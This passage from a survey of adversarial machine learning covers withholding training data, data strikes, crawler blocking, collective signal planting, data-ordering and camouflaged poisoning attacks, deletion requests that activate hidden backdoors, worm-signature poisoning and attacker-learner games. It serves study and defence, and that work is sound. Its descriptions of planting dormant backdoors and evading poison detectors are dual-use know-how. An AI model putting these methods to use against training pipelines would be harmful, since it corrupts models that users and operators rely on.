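and obtain values of $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main collections. (The $b$ in this formula isn't comparable with the values in the table.) When $k$ is below 1, extra data is worth more to a larger model, so withholding the same share of the data does more harm to a large model than to a small one. On the original Chinchilla measurements $k$ was much closer to 1, and the older formula did about as well.

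A developer can also train on the remaining data more than once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a standard way to account for this, in which each further pass over the same text is worth less than the one before. With $U$ unique tokens and $R$ extra passes, the effective amount of data is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=U\Big(1+R^{*}\big(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\big)\Big),$$

which can never exceed $U(1+R^{*})$. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), put $R^{*}$ at about 15. Suppose a developer who had planned to use every token once loses half of them and goes through the rest twice. The effective amount of data is then 98% of what it would have been, and with $b=0.366$ the data-dependent term rises by 0.6% instead of 29%. Training takes no more computation than before. Even a developer who lost 95% of the data and repeated the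 rest 20 times would, by this formula, see the term rise by only about a fifth.

Uniform withholding by a minority is nearly useless against a developer with a large corpus, unless the developer already repeats its data many times.

### Losing the only source

The scaling law describes average loss over all text. A model can have a low average loss and still contain no information about a subject if every document on that subject is missing from its training data.

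Developers have withheld data from their own models by filtering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models that know little about biological weapons and can't easily be taught about them later. They compiled a list of terms characteristic of the subject from about 24,000 scientific documents and removed any training document that contained at least two of them, which took out 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

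The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat-related knowledge, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension didn't noticeably change. Removing 8.4% of the data evenly would have raised the data-dependent term by about 3%, and the repeated text offset most of that increase, so the models lost this knowledge because of which documents were removed rather than how many.

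The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still resisted learning it better than any model protected only by methods applied after pretraining. But a filtered model could still answer the questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Filtering seems to keep a model from learning facts but not from picking up habits. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a habit such as rudeness can develop from almost any text.

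O'Brien and colleagues could search the whole corpus and delete whatever they chose. An outsider has to control every copy of the material, including other people's quotations and summaries of it. A publisher with the only archive of a trade journal may be able to do that, but a newspaper whose stories appear on dozens of other sites can't.

### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to pressure a company, but one person acting alone has no leverage. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who gave up the large technology companies' services for six miserable weeks, which made no difference to the companies.

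Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes by larger groups using ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One of their two datasets has a million ratings from 6,040 users, and the other has 20 million ratings. They deleted the strikers' ratings, retrained the recommender and tested it on ratings they had held back. For example, if a user liked 12 of her test films, they counted how many of those 12 the recommender ranked in its top 12. Strikers could still use the site, but they saw films ranked by average rating instead of by their own taste. Vincent and colleagues also simulated boycotts, in which users leave altogether and add nothing to the recommender's score.

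With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of the films that users liked. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, while a boycott by the same share reduced it to 53.9%. The strike's effect was large relative to what personalization adds, because ranking films by average rating alone would have found about 76%. By that measure, the strike removed 50.2% of the benefit of personalization on the smaller dataset and 37.0% on the larger one. A strike by 37.5% of users set the smaller recommender back to the level of a method from 1999.

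Most of that damage fell on the strikers, who lost all personalization. Since they were 30% of users, their loss accounts for roughly 30 of the 50 or 37 points. Users who didn't strike lost 25.4% of the benefit on the smaller dataset but only 4.2% on the larger, where enough people with similar tastes remained. On the larger dataset, 77% of users would have to strike before the others lost 25.4%. Quartz calculated that 30% of Netflix's users would be about 55 million people.

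A strike by similar people is more like selective removal. When half of the women withheld their ratings, the recommender found 0.38% fewer of the films that other women liked and 0.09% fewer of those that men liked. When users under 18 went on strike, the effect on their own group was nine times as large as on everyone else. These effects are tiny in absolute terms, and a strike by half of the artists slightly improved the recommendations for other artists. Still, the results suggest that organizers would do better to recruit most of the fans of one genre than the same number of users at random.

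The simulations assume that the company deletes all the strikers' past ratings and retrains without them. They also leave out the possibility that worse recommendations drive other users away, which would make a strike more effective.

The diminishing returns that protect a company with a lot of data can help a smaller rival. Vincent and Hecht, in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, propose that users give their data to a competitor instead of only withholding it. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, cite the result that data from about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best possible performance. Users can contribute their data this way without giving up the original service. This may not put pressure on the original company, since a rival may lack the money to compete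 even with a good model.

### Blocking crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to say which crawlers may fetch which pages, but crawlers can ignore these requests.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly owners were adopting such restrictions by auditing 14,000 web domains used in three large training corpora. Within about a year, owners had used robots.txt to forbid the crawling of roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used corpus, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted the crawling of 45% of C4. Losing 5% of the text uniformly would raise the data-dependent term by about 2%, but the restrictions fall much more heavily on the best sources, and Longpre and colleagues warn that they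 will make training data less varied and less up to date.

Robots.txt keeps data from a crawler only if the crawler obeys it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the instructions on their university's websites and tracked how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that sells publishers a way to charge AI crawlers, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem and can count only the bots it recognises.

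Website owners can also have their servers refuse a crawler's requests. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. A month later it accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary browser to get past such blocks. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

The best evidence about the effect on models comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), in which Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. Excluding the major publishers did lower performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, which would be expected if specialised knowledge has far fewer sources than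 general knowledge. Larger models could lose more, since they learn more of the obscure facts that appear on only a few sites.

### Deletion requests

Blocking a crawler affects only future collection. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase personal data it already holds, but erasing a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. *Data Leverage* uses the term "data laundering" for a company that deletes the data but keeps what the model learned from it. But regulators can prevent this, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the face recognition models it had trained on them.

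Retraining without the deleted records is the sure way to remove their influence, but developers often prefer machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model. For language models, the adjustment may not last. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can usually undo existing methods of suppressing knowledge. In their own tests one such method quickly stopped working after they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A model that never saw the data had nothing to recover. (Deletion requests can also serve an attacker who has planted poison in advance, which is a danger of retraining.)

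### Keeping behaviour out of sight

Criminals and armed forces can't use deletion rights against the people who study them, so they try to avoid being observed. The spammer in the toy example avoids sending mail to the addresses where the filter's maker collects it. Some malware does nothing harmful when it detects that it is running on a researcher's test machine. Some phishing sites use cloaking, which means they show an innocent page to visitors that look like a security company's crawler. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) examined 112,005 phishing sites and found that the share using cloaking code that runs in the visitor's browser rose from about 23% to 34% in 14 months.

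Armed forces reserve some radar and radio settings for wartime. The US military calls these "wartime reserve modes" and defines them by the advantage they give if an opponent hasn't seen them before. The practice is older than machine learning, but it also leaves an enemy's signal classifier with no examples of these modes to train on.

This is the most effective form of selective removal, because the adversary produces the behaviour and can sometimes hide every example of it. However, hiding it has drawbacks for the adversary. A spammer who avoids all monitored addresses reaches fewer people, and a radar mode that nobody uses in peacetime gets less testing. The secrecy also ends with use, because the first wave of cloaked pages to reach real victims leads to reports that become training examples.

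### Altering data together

Users who act together can also change their data instead of withdrawing it. Hardt and colleagues gave a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), and Gauthier, Bach and Jordan extended it in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025). In the basic strategy, called signal planting, every member adds an agreed mark to their example and gives the example an agreed label. The group succeeds if the platform's model then gives that label to anything with the mark.

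Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data. Suppose that there is plenty of data and that the model simply picks the most frequent label for each kind of input. The group then controls the answer for a marked input $\tilde{x}$ if

$$\alpha\,p(\tilde{x})>(1-\alpha)\,\Delta(\tilde{x}),$$

where $p(\tilde{x})$ is the share of the group's altered examples that look like $\tilde{x}$. $\Delta(\tilde{x})$ is the lead that the strongest competing label has over the group's label in everyone else's data for that input. Suppose that reviewers on a shopping site agree on an unusual phrase and always give five stars with it, and that the model looks only at the phrase. If one ordinary review in 1,000 combines the phrase with one star and none combines it with five, $\Delta$ is 0.001. A group that supplies just over 0.1% of the reviews can then outvote them. If the same people withheld their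 reviews, a model that followed the scaling law would see its data-dependent term rise by about 0.04%.

Little genuine data contradicts the link between the mark and the agreed label, as with a backdoor's rare trigger. When a group wants to control several marked inputs, success rises in steps, because the model starts giving each input the label the group wants at a different value of $\alpha$. Members who can't change their labels can still take part. Those whose examples already have the agreed label add the mark, and the others make sure that theirs don't contain it.

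Gauthier and colleagues also found that a group's absolute size matters. Members can pool their data to estimate in advance whether a plan will work, and the margin of error for $n$ members is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. One percent of a platform with a million users is 10,000 people, whose estimates are ten times as precise as those of 100 people on a platform with 10,000 users. The researchers conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, whereas the reverse is true in a data strike. They used synthetic data in their experiments, so this conclusion remains a prediction about real platforms.

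Coordinated alteration, a form of poisoning, achieves more per person than withholding, but it carries risks that a user who stops leaving reviews does not run. The company may detect the altered examples and delete them, though *Data Leverage* points out that this turns the attack into a data strike, so the group still gets the weaker effect of withholding. Alteration also usually involves deceiving someone and can harm other users, and the paper warns that it could fall under computer fraud law in the United States.

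### Hiding single values and changing the order

A data supplier can withhold parts of a record instead of all of it. Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues called this adversarial missingness in *Deception by Omission* (2023) and used it to make a learner miss a real cause of an effect.

Suppose a factory reports on 200 workers, half of whom handled a solvent. Of those 100, 40 fell ill, compared with 10 of the other 100. The factory leaves the solvent field blank for 33 of the workers who handled it and fell ill. An analyst who drops incomplete records now sees 7 ill workers among the 67 who handled the solvent (10.4%) and 10 among the 100 who didn't (10%). The link between the solvent and illness almost disappears, although every value in the table is true. If the factory had left 33 fields blank at random, the illness rates would have stayed close to 40% and 10%.

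Filling in the blanks doesn't help much. Among the 17 ill workers with complete records, 7 handled the solvent, so an analyst who fills the gaps in the same proportion marks about 14 of the 33 as exposed and gets illness rates of about 26% and 24%. In *Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024), Koyuncu and colleagues attacked three common ways of dealing with missing values and made statistically significant features in real datasets look insignificant by hiding less than 20% of the values. The data alone generally don't show why a value is missing. Finding out requires going back to the source, and here, tracing a few of the 33 workers would reveal the pattern.

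A data-ordering attack changes the order in which a learner sees its training data, without removing any of it. The order matters because each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced. For example, suppose a running estimate starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new value, and the data are 50 zeros and 50 ones. In random order, the estimate typically ends within about 0.1 of 0.5. If all the zeros come first, it ends at 0.995, and if all the ones come first, it ends at 0.005.

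Shumailov and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). Their attacker controls the software that feeds examples to the learner and uses a surrogate model to decide which come next. A single pass in the attacker's order could slow learning or erase earlier progress. The attacker could also plant a backdoor by choosing genuine examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. Checking the dataset wouldn't reveal the attack because every file is intact. But the attacker needs access to the training system, which a user or website owner doesn't have. A learner can also prevent the attack by drawing the order at random and verifying that the software follows it.

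### How learners respond

A learner that loses access to data can often use an old copy. Common Crawl keeps its past crawls, so a site that blocks crawlers today may have been in the archive for years. Withholding therefore works best for new material. A news site that blocks crawlers can keep its future reporting out of training sets, but an illustrator with a long public career can't withhold most of her style, because existing copies of her work already show it.

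The learner can also pay for withheld data. In 2024, OpenAI signed agreements with News Corp and Reddit that gave it access to their content. If a publisher withheld its data to get paid, its refusal succeeds when the learner pays, but the learner still gets the data.

A developer can use substitutes for withheld documents as long as someone else covers the same subject. The developer can also have an existing model generate text, which may pass on facts from the withheld documents if that model trained on them earlier. Generated text can't supply a fact that neither the model nor its sources contain. Developers can commission new material, but this can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues drew on biology, chemistry and computer security datasets and tests that they say cost more than $200,000, and those cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

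A model that can search the web may not need the data in training. The models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information from a passage they were given, so a site owner who wants to keep information from a model also has to block the crawlers that fetch pages for live answers.

Finally, the learner can ignore the refusal, so robots.txt mainly stops the developers who respect it. Longpre and colleagues note that the restrictions also shut out academic and non-commercial researchers, who are less able than large companies to buy licences.

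### Whether refusal is an attack

One objection to treating the withholding of training data as a branch of adversarial machine learning is that refusing permission isn't an attack. A photographer has no obligation to give an AI company her pictures, and if she keeps them to herself, the company is no worse off than if she had never taken them. Calling her an attacker suggests that the company already owned the data.

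The objection to calling refusals "attacks" is right in most cases. Readers outside this field will hear a moral judgement in the word, and "refusal" better describes what a photographer or a website owner does. Anyone assessing a model's weaknesses still has to take refusals into account, because a medical model trained without the main journals makes the same mistakes whatever the publishers' motives were.

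Data strikers want to make a product worse, as workers on strike want to stop production, but this intention to cause harm doesn't settle the question either. *Data Leverage* judges that withholding raises fewer legal and ethical problems than poisoning, though it still raises some. A strike against a system that helps disabled people use the web would hurt those people first, and removing material from a shared resource such as Wikipedia would harm its readers as well as the companies that train on it.

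It is better to ask whether the party withholding data deceives the developer and whether it has a duty to disclose. When a site lists its restrictions in robots.txt, the developer can see exactly what is missing and can look elsewhere or warn users about the gap. The factory that blanks out 33 fields presents its table as an honest record with a few gaps. If the law also requires the factory to report exposure, it had no right to withhold that data.

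## How the attacks interact when models are retrained

A deployed model affects the data its successor learns from. For example, a spam filter determines which messages people see, and their reactions become labels for the next version. An attack on one version can therefore become a different attack on the next.

### One spam filter over several rounds

Before any attack, the toy spam filter gives "prize" a score of 13.7 and "meeting" a score of 0.07. A spammer then sends 64 messages that contain both words. The odds for each message come to exactly 1, so the filter delivers them all, and so far the attack is only evasion.

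At the end of the month, the operator retrains the filter on the old mail plus the new. If nobody reports the 64 evasive messages and the operator counts unreported mail as legitimate, they become mislabelled training data. The word "prize" then occurs in 66 of the 164 messages labelled legitimate, its score falls to just under 1, and the spammer can use it without disguise.

Suppose that users report all 64. Every label is correct, but "meeting" now occurs in 66 of 164 spam messages, and its score rises to just over 1. A letter whose only known word is "meeting" goes to the junk folder. Suppose 40 such letters arrive the next month and nobody checks the folder. If the operator counts its contents as spam, the score rises again, to 1.29, although the spammer has sent nothing more.

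If users report half of the messages and ignore the rest, "prize" scores 2.09 and "meeting" scores 0.48. The two scores multiply to exactly 1, so spam containing both words still gets through.

### When a filter against poison removes honest data

An operator who discovers the attack may start sanitizing the training data. A detector that always discards the most suspicious 5% of examples will remove legitimate ones whenever less than 5% of the data is poisoned. If 1% is poisoned, at least four fifths of the discarded examples are legitimate, and they are probably unusual ones, such as mail in a minority language.

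An attacker can also choose which honest data the operator throws away. Suppose 20 honest messages about disputes at work contain the word "grievance", and the operator discards every message containing a word if most of the messages with that word are known attacks. The attacker sends 30 crude attack messages containing "grievance". The operator recognises all 30, finds that they make up 60% of the messages with that word, and discards all 50, which leaves the learner with no honest examples containing it.

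This poison works because the operator catches it. Training-data denial is usually weak because a few remaining examples can be enough for the learner, but here the operator's own rule can remove those too. A careful operator would use a less crude rule, though any rule that filters examples by their resemblance to known poison is somewhat vulnerable to the same attack.

### When a smaller pool gives poison more weight

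Website owners who block crawlers leave the learner with less honest data. Whether this helps an attacker depends on whether the missing data would have contradicted the planted data. If the toy filter loses half of its mail evenly, the attacker needs 32 messages instead of 64 to push "meeting" past even odds. The same loss slightly hurts an attacker who plants 18 messages containing the invented string "xq7", because the string then scores 0.071 instead of 0.062.

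Blocking therefore makes little difference to a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it can matter much more for a false claim that genuine documents contradict. Suppose a corpus holds 200 accurate documents and 50 planted ones on an obscure subject, and the publishers of 150 of the accurate documents block the developer's crawler. The planted documents rise from a fifth of the material on that subject to half, while their share of the whole corpus barely changes.

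Blocking could still help a backdoor indirectly, because a developer who is short of text may train on the remaining documents more than once. If the backdoor's success depends on the number of training steps on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues suspect, 125 poisoned documents used twice might work as well as 250 used once. This is speculative, since a repeated document may have less effect than a new one.

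### Worm signatures

The red herring attack on worm filters can defeat even a learner that retrains instantly. The simplest learner that Newsome and colleagues attacked builds a signature from every byte string common to the captured copies, including 400 irrelevant ones that the worm's author planted, and blocks only traffic that contains all of them. Later copies leave out one string and no longer match. Once the learner has captured one of these and corrected the signature, the next copies leave out another string. The signature blocks nothing until the learner has captured 400 copies.

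In the model, a worm scans 4.3 billion internet addresses at random. A million belong to vulnerable machines, and the learner monitors 1,000. At first, the worm therefore infects about 1,000 machines for each copy that the learner captures. Without the irrelevant strings, a learner that needs five copies stops the worm after 4,990 infections. With them, the worm infects 330,000 machines, a third of those vulnerable. Faster retraining can't help, because the model already assumes that every new signature reaches all machines instantly. More monitoring would help: by the same formula, a learner with 10,000 monitored addresses would hold the worm to about 39,000 infections.

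The author can also include each string in each copy with a fixed probability $p$. After the learner has captured $s$ copies, about $400p^s$ irrelevant strings have occurred in all of them, and the signature misses a new copy with probability

$$1-p^{\,400p^{s}}.$$

With $p=0.995$, it still misses 70% of new copies after 100 captures. Hamsa, a later system that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms, misses only 5% under the same conditions.

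Naive Bayes learners can resist both versions, but Newsome and colleagues found another attack on them. Suppose ten strings occur together in 5% of ordinary traffic, perhaps because one kind of request always contains them. The worm's author puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm copies and 5% of ordinary traffic, so it multiplies a message's score by 6. An innocent request with all ten strings scores $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. A worm copy contains only three of the strings, plus the bytes the worm needs to work. If those bytes occur in one ordinary message in 100,000, the copy scores $6^3\times 100{,}000$, or about 22 million.

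Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks the legitimate requests. Every label is correct, and capturing more copies of the worm doesn't help. The attacker can also choose which legitimate traffic to block. For email, Newsome and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fill spam with words from job offers, so that a filter trained on it blocks real offers.

An attacker can mislead a signature generator more easily if they can get harmless traffic into the pool of suspected worms. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack in which each infected machine sends a decoy with each copy of the worm. The decoy shares some random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes that exploit the victim's software. Polygraph, the system under attack, groups similar traffic before it extracts a signature.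 It tends to group each worm copy with its own decoy instead of with other copies, so the signature leaves out the exploit bytes.

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with 80% noise. With one decoy per copy, or 50% noise, the attack defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in 44% of 45 trials. With a different set of planted strings, it did so in 20% of 20 trials. Two decoys per copy raised these rates to 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original code wasn't public. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) derived lower bounds on how long any learner of this general kind, not only Polygraph, needs to find the right signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

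### The game between attacker and learner

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues proposed in 2004, the learner loses utility when it measures features and when it makes mistakes. The spammer loses utility with every change to a message and gains utility when spam gets through. In their experiments, a delivered spam message gave the spammer 20 units of utility and each added word took away 1, so adding more than 20 words always meant a net loss.

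An example with the same values shows why the two sides may keep changing their strategies. The learner gains 1 for each message it classifies correctly, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10 for each legitimate message it blocks. There are 100 messages of each kind. The spammer can send plain spam or add five innocent words to every message. The learner can count innocent words as evidence of legitimate mail or ignore them, but if it ignores them, it blocks five legitimate messages that it would otherwise have let through. Each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the spammer's.

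| | Plain spam | Padded spam |
|---|---|---|
| Count innocent words | 200, 0 | 0, 1,500 |
| Ignore innocent words | 145, 0 | 145, −500 |

If the learner counts innocent words as evidence that an email is legitimate, the spammer should add them. The learner should then ignore those words, which makes adding them a waste of money, so the spammer stops. The learner can then safely count them as evidence again.

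A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. No cell in the table is an equilibrium, but one exists if both sides choose at random. In it, the learner counts innocent words in 25% of messages, and the spammer pads 27.5% of the spam. The learner's average payoff is then 145 and the spammer's is zero.

The learner does better by announcing its rule first. If it counts innocent words in slightly less than a quarter of messages, padding loses the spammer money on average, so a rational spammer sends plain spam and the learner gets almost 159. The spammer may know the rule, but must not be able to predict whether the learner will count innocent words in a particular message.

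Real filters have far too many possible strategies for such calculations. Dalvi and colleagues instead let the spammer make the best reply to an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and then let the learner reply to that. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer would send in place of $x$. The new filter estimates the probability of seeing message $x'$ as spam by adding up every original that the spammer would have turned into it:

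$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}).$$

The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. These results are good, but they depend on generous assumptions: each side knows the other's costs, and the original training data is clean. Because it assumes clean data, the method offers no protection against poisoning.

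When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game between spammer and filter, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels instead of settling. The spammer added the words most indicative of legitimate email, and the retrained filter stopped counting them as evidence that a message was legitimate. The spammer then switched to other words, the first set became rare in spam again, and the next filter went back to counting them as evidence of legitimate email.

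Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the learner the leader and the sender of the mail the follower. The learner commits to parameters $w$, and the sender sees them before altering any messages. The learner pays for errors and for a complicated model. The sender pays when a message gets a high spam score and also for changing it. If $R(w)$ contains the sender's cheapest replies to $w$, the learner chooses

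$$w^{*}\in\arg\min_w\;\max_{D\in R(w)}\;C(w,D),$$

where $C$ is the learner's cost on the altered messages $D$. This choice and the sender's reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. A Nash strategy is riskier for the learner because it carries no guarantee if the attacker can probe the filter, behaves irrationally, or picks a different equilibrium.

The filters were trained on old email and tested on later email from four collections. The game-based filters generally did better than ordinary ones on three collections. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. The best leader-follower filter significantly beat ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against a filter designed for simultaneous moves, it won only 16 and lost 14. Planning for the sender's reply therefore seems useful, but the evidence that the order of moves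 matters is weak. The spammers in those collections had never seen these filters, so the tests don't show how well the filters would work against spammers who had.

Poisoning reverses the order of moves, because the attacker plants data first and the learner then trains on it. When a model is repeatedly retrained, the attacker and the learner take turns moving first. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton describe the same cycle of evasion and updating in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. Dalvi and colleagues' experiment suggests that the cycle need not stabilize.

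### Deletion requests that uncover poison

An attacker can plant poison that has no effect until someone deletes other data. In the toy filter, suppose the attacker gets 18 messages containing "xq7" into the legitimate pile and 18 into the spam pile. The string scores exactly 1, so the filter junks a message that contains both "xq7" and "prize". The attacker then asks the operator to erase the 18 messages in the spam pile. After retraining, "xq7" scores 0.062, and the same message gets through.

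*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker adds two sets of altered images to the training data. The poison set is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image, and the camouflage set counteracts the poison. Both sets are made by gradient matching and keep their correct labels, and no pixel value changes by more than 16 out of 255. A model trained on all the data classifies the chosen image correctly. If the attacker then has the camouflage deleted, the model retrained without it misclassifies the image.

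The attack worked on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets even when the victim retrained from scratch, so better unlearning methods wouldn't prevent it. The attacker also chooses the timing. Di and colleagues imagine someone waiting until just before an election to make a social network's filter accept an indecent picture of a politician. The main version of the attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's design and can compute its gradients.

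Later attacks hide backdoors in the same way. *ReVeil* (2025) prepares the poison and camouflage without access to the victim's model, then restores the backdoor through ordinary deletion requests. In control experiments from *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the backdoor worked before any deletion when the camouflage was left out, so the camouflage was what kept it dormant. Deleting the same number of random clean images lowered ordinary accuracy by a similar amount, so an operator can't treat such a drop as a sign of attack.

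Deleting harmless data can be an attack too. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack that makes the learner unlearn benign but informative examples. None of the passive poison detectors in its CIFAR-10 tests flagged these examples, which contain no poison. Di and colleagues also describe earlier work by Marchant and colleagues, in which poison forces an unlearning system to retrain from scratch far more often than usual.

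If an operator deletes only some of the poison before retraining, the examples left behind can restore the backdoor. In *Potion*, Schoepf (2024) reports that retraining from scratch without the poison the defender had found repaired only 40.68% of the damage. The paper's own method, which adjusts the trained model instead, repaired 93.72%. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, finding half of them may achieve little. An operator who finds 250 of 500 poisoned documents still has 250 left, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

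### Models that never stop training

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks without starting from scratch each time. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who can access the data for only one task and can't see the model. The paper notes that most standard defences assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned. If there are 20 tasks of equal size and the attacker controls one, the poison is 5% of all the training data, but it can be all of the data the detector examines during that task. "Exemplar-free" means the learner keeps no old examples, so it can't compare the new data with them.

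*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) separates attacks that hit a fixed number of tasks from those that hit more tasks in proportion to the length of training. It also separates attacks by whether the amount of poison in each one is bounded. The effect of a single poisoned month may fade as clean data arrives, but a spammer who poisons every month gives the model no time to recover.

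Some systems learn from each request as it arrives, with no separate training step. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on ALEX, a database index that adapts its structure to the data stored in it. A carefully chosen series of entries made its memory use grow exponentially and crashed it within seconds on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. On a server with 512 gigabytes, the crash took about ten minutes.

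### Speed, labels and secrecy

Fast retraining helps the learner against evasion because a disguise stops working sooner, but it also helps an attacker who poisons the data, because planted data takes effect sooner and the operator has less time to inspect it. Speed also has little value if each new model can no longer detect the previous attack. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, each filter learned only from the latest round, so the spammer's old words became useful again. Newsome and colleagues assume that the learner keeps all its earlier samples, since otherwise an attacker could stop it from ever finding a correct signature. But this also keeps any poisoned samples, so the operator needs a way to remove old data selectively.

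Cheap labels, such as user reports and the contents of the junk folder, mostly favour the attacker, who can influence them. A spam filter's operator could pay people to label a small random sample of delivered and junked mail, which would reveal that legitimate emails about meetings were being junked. For worms, software that monitors a server during an attack would keep out Perdisci and colleagues' decoys. Correct labels alone don't stop the red herring attack, but the same kind of monitoring can identify which bytes caused the break-in, and a signature built from those bytes would ignore the irrelevant strings. Some systems produce their own labels, such as a database that measures how long each query takes. Schuster and colleagues note that this gives an attacker no direct way to falsify the labels. The attacker can still choose the queries, however.

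Keeping updates secret helps the learner, but sometimes only a little. To drop strings one at a time, the worm's author has to find out when each new signature comes into use. The version with random strings doesn't need this information. In Newsome and colleagues' model it infected 305,000 machines, compared with 330,000 when strings were dropped one at a time, so hiding the updates would have protected only 25,000. Secrecy should matter more against a spammer who needs thousands of test messages to find good words, especially if the operator retrains before the search is finished.
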